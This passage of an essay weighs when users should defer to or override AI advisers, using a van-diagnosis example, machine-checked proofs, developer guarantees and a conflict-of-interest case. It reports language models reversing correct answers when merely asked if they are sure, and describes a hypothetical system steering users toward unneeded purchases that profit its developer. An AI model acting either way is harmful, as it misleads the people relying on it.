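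This difference matters if she can get a second opinion. Suppose a mechanic can settle the question for £100, and a mistake costs the dealership £800. At 90% confidence, she expects an unchecked diagnosis to cost £80, so she never calls the mechanic, and the dealership loses about £8,000 on 100 vans. If she weighs all her evidence, she calls him for the 34 disputed vans, which costs £3,400. The three mistakes that she and the system both make cost another £2,400, bringing the total to £5,800. Her judgement is too weak to overrule the system, but it is still worth keeping because she can use it to choose which answers to check.

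### When overriding a better adviser pays

When there is no mechanic to call, the trainee should override the system only on vans for which she is more likely to be right than it is. If she overrides it on a share $f$ of the vans, and on those vans she is right with probability $u$ and it is right with probability $a$, her overall accuracy changes by

$$f\,(u - a)$$

Suppose 10 of the 100 vans arrive without service records. The system has little data on these and gets 5 right, while the trainee, who has driven them, gets 8 right. Of the other 90, the system gets 85 right and she gets 62, so their overall accuracy is still 90% and 70%. If she follows the system except when the records are missing, she will get 93 vans right, more than either could alone.

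Now suppose she overrides the system whenever she feels sure. She feels sure about 30 of the vans and gets 24 of them right. That is 80%, compared with her usual 70%, so her confidence is a sign of better accuracy. But the system gets 27 of the same 30 right, so her overrides reduce the total she gets right from 90 to 87. Feeling sure is therefore not enough reason for her to think she is more accurate than the system.

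People may find it hard to tell these situations apart. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were often wrong when they felt almost certain, and the professionals studied by Logg and colleagues lost accuracy by discounting good advice. Considering more evidence would never hurt someone who weighed it perfectly, but a person who overrates her own judgement may do better by following a rule. The trainee could decide in advance to override the system only for vans with missing records, and then record which of them was right each time.

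Lange's conditions could serve as such a rule, though the last one is easy to abuse because almost anyone who dislikes an answer can think of something the AI might not have considered. A stricter version would require the user to name the missing information and explain why it should change the answer.

Lange also argues that his view would help people keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. If those skills fade, overriding becomes less useful over time. Suppose the trainee stops test-driving vans because the system is usually right, and her accuracy on vans without records falls from 80% to 50%. She would then gain nothing by overriding the system, and nobody at the dealership could do better.

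### Public records and checkable answers

So far, the trainee has known exactly how accurate the system is. Real users rarely do, so their deference is justified only if they have good evidence of its accuracy on the kind of question they are asking. If nine-tenths of the questions are about cars and the rest are about vans, a system that is right 90% of the time overall could be right on 95% of the car questions but only 45% of the van questions. A useful public record would therefore give separate results for each domain and include the failures.

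Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the standard for justified deference. To meet it, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close because they do one narrow job, have been through rigorous clinical testing, and give doctors a way to question odd results.

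Mathematics shows what a stronger public record could look like. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased AI system solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company took three down because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

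In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every definition and step in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones, and rejects a step with the wrong sign. The check is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or an AI. Readers still have to trust the checking program, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem people wanted solved, but that is usually much easier than checking a long proof by hand.

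Nobody needs to defer to the AI about a proof that a computer has checked, so deference matters only for the other 55% or so of the papers. The checked proofs provide a track record for judging the AI's work on those papers, but they aren't a random sample, since the results that are easiest to write in Lean may also be the easiest to get right. Mathematicians could get better evidence by closely examining 100 unchecked papers chosen at random. If 97 were correct, they could be fairly confident that between 92% and 99% of all the unchecked papers were.

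The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the papers, reflect only the errors found within a day, so the true error rate may be higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the system had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. This low success rate doesn't necessarily make its proofs less trustworthy, because that depends on how often the proofs it produces are right. The success rate is useful to a mathematician deciding whether to give the system a new problem.

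Public checking can also make prestige a better guide. If mathematicians use a system because they have checked its proofs, a student who copies them benefits from their work, much as a newcomer benefits from copying a hunter whom experienced hunters respect. The mathematicians' respect is good evidence of the system's ability in mathematics, but little evidence of how well it handles tenancy law. Few other subjects have anything like a proof checker, so the next best option may be for developers to publish forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, such as a price for every van on the lot, and let outsiders compare them with what happened. It would also help if colleagues could see each other checking answers, as in Biswas's simulation.

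### Bearing a cost for being wrong

Users who can't check an answer can look at what its source stands to lose. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), Henrich argued that learners guard against deception by watching whether people act on what they say. Someone who calls a wild mushroom safe and then eats it is more convincing than someone who only recommends it, because a person who secretly thought it was poisonous would be unlikely to eat it. Henrich called such actions credibility-enhancing displays. They show that a person is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong.

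An AI system can't back up its claim that a mushroom is safe by eating it. Bell lists practical vulnerability to the consequences of one's judgements among the human qualities that AI lacks. An AI risks nothing by standing by its answer, so its firmness doesn't add credibility the way eating the mushroom would. Giving way isn't necessarily a sign of honesty either. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user just asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate on average as a result.

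The developer can bear a cost, however. Suppose it charges £20 for each gearbox diagnosis and promises to pay £100 whenever one is wrong. If its system is right 90% of the time, it pays out an average of £10 per diagnosis and keeps the other £10. If the system is right only 60% of the time, it pays out £40 on average and loses £20. A developer that knows its system is poor would therefore avoid making this promise. Any promised payment between £50 and £200 would leave the better system's developer with a profit and the worse system's developer with a loss. The trainee could therefore learn something about a system's accuracy from the offer, even if she had never seen either system's record.

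A guarantee has limits as evidence. A rich company might accept losses for a while to attract customers, or it could write so many exclusions into the contract that it seldom had to pay. The guarantee is also worth little where nobody finds out that an answer was wrong. But it would partly meet Sparrow and colleagues' demand that somebody accept responsibility, and it gives the developer a reason to care about a single mispriced van.

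Publishing proofs that anyone can check also exposes a developer to criticism for its mistakes. OpenAI publicly withdrew three papers, which was embarrassing. A company that preferred to hide errors could have published only its favourite results, in a form few people could check.

### An adviser that serves its owner

Even an accurate AI can give bad advice when its owner gains from that advice. Lange suggests that AI could reduce conflicts of interest because it works without the social and economic pressures that influence human experts. But the company behind the AI still has revenue to earn. Baril notes that, on Zagzebski's account, believing what people tell us requires trust in their sincerity as well as their accuracy. Unlike people reading a thermometer, AI users also have to consider what the system's owner wanted it to say.

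Practice Fusion, an American company, sold software that doctors used to keep patient records and that showed them alerts with treatment advice. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (2020), the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for using the software to influence what doctors prescribed. A doctor could have found most of the software's advice sound and still have been wrong to follow it on pain relief. The alerts were much simpler than a chatbot, but the problem would be the same with one.

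A good overall record can hide this kind of bias. Suppose the developer of the gearbox system also sells replacement gearboxes for one model of van. Five of the 100 vans are that model, and the system is right about only 1 of them because it recommends unnecessary replacements for the other 4. It is right about 89 of the remaining 95 vans, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. Outsiders could detect the bias by checking how often the system's errors benefit its developer. If an unbiased system's errors were equally likely to benefit the developer or not, the chance that 16 or more of its last 20 errors would do so is about 0.6%.

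Once the trainee knows about the conflict of interest, she can tell which answers to distrust. If she is right 70% of the time whatever the model, this is what she should expect from each policy:

| Policy | Vans she gets right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 90 |
| Ignore it on the model its developer profits from | 92.5 |
| Stop using it altogether | 70 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest can therefore make a system more useful, even though it makes the system look worse. The trainee might understandably feel deceived and stop using the system, but she would then lose far more correct answers than she lost to the bias.

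That holds only if the mistakes are about equally serious. If a mistake on the affected model were more than nine times as serious as any other, and the trainee couldn't tell which vans were affected, she would do better to stop using the system. An alert that leads a doctor to prescribe opioids unnecessarily could easily be that much worse than an ordinary error. If all mistakes were equally serious, the trainee wouldn't do better alone until the developer had a stake in nearly a third of the vans.

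People also lose trust in systems that still deserve it. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who bet on their own forecasts instead of the formula's gave up more than a fifth of what they could have expected to earn. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors rejected most of the AI's correct diagnoses when they had little trust in it.

The harm from losing deserved trust is harder to notice than the harm from trusting too much. If a doctor follows an AI's wrong diagnosis, somebody may investigate and blame the AI, but if she ignores a correct one, people may assume that the case was difficult. A fair public record would therefore also count the cases where people overruled the AI when it was right.
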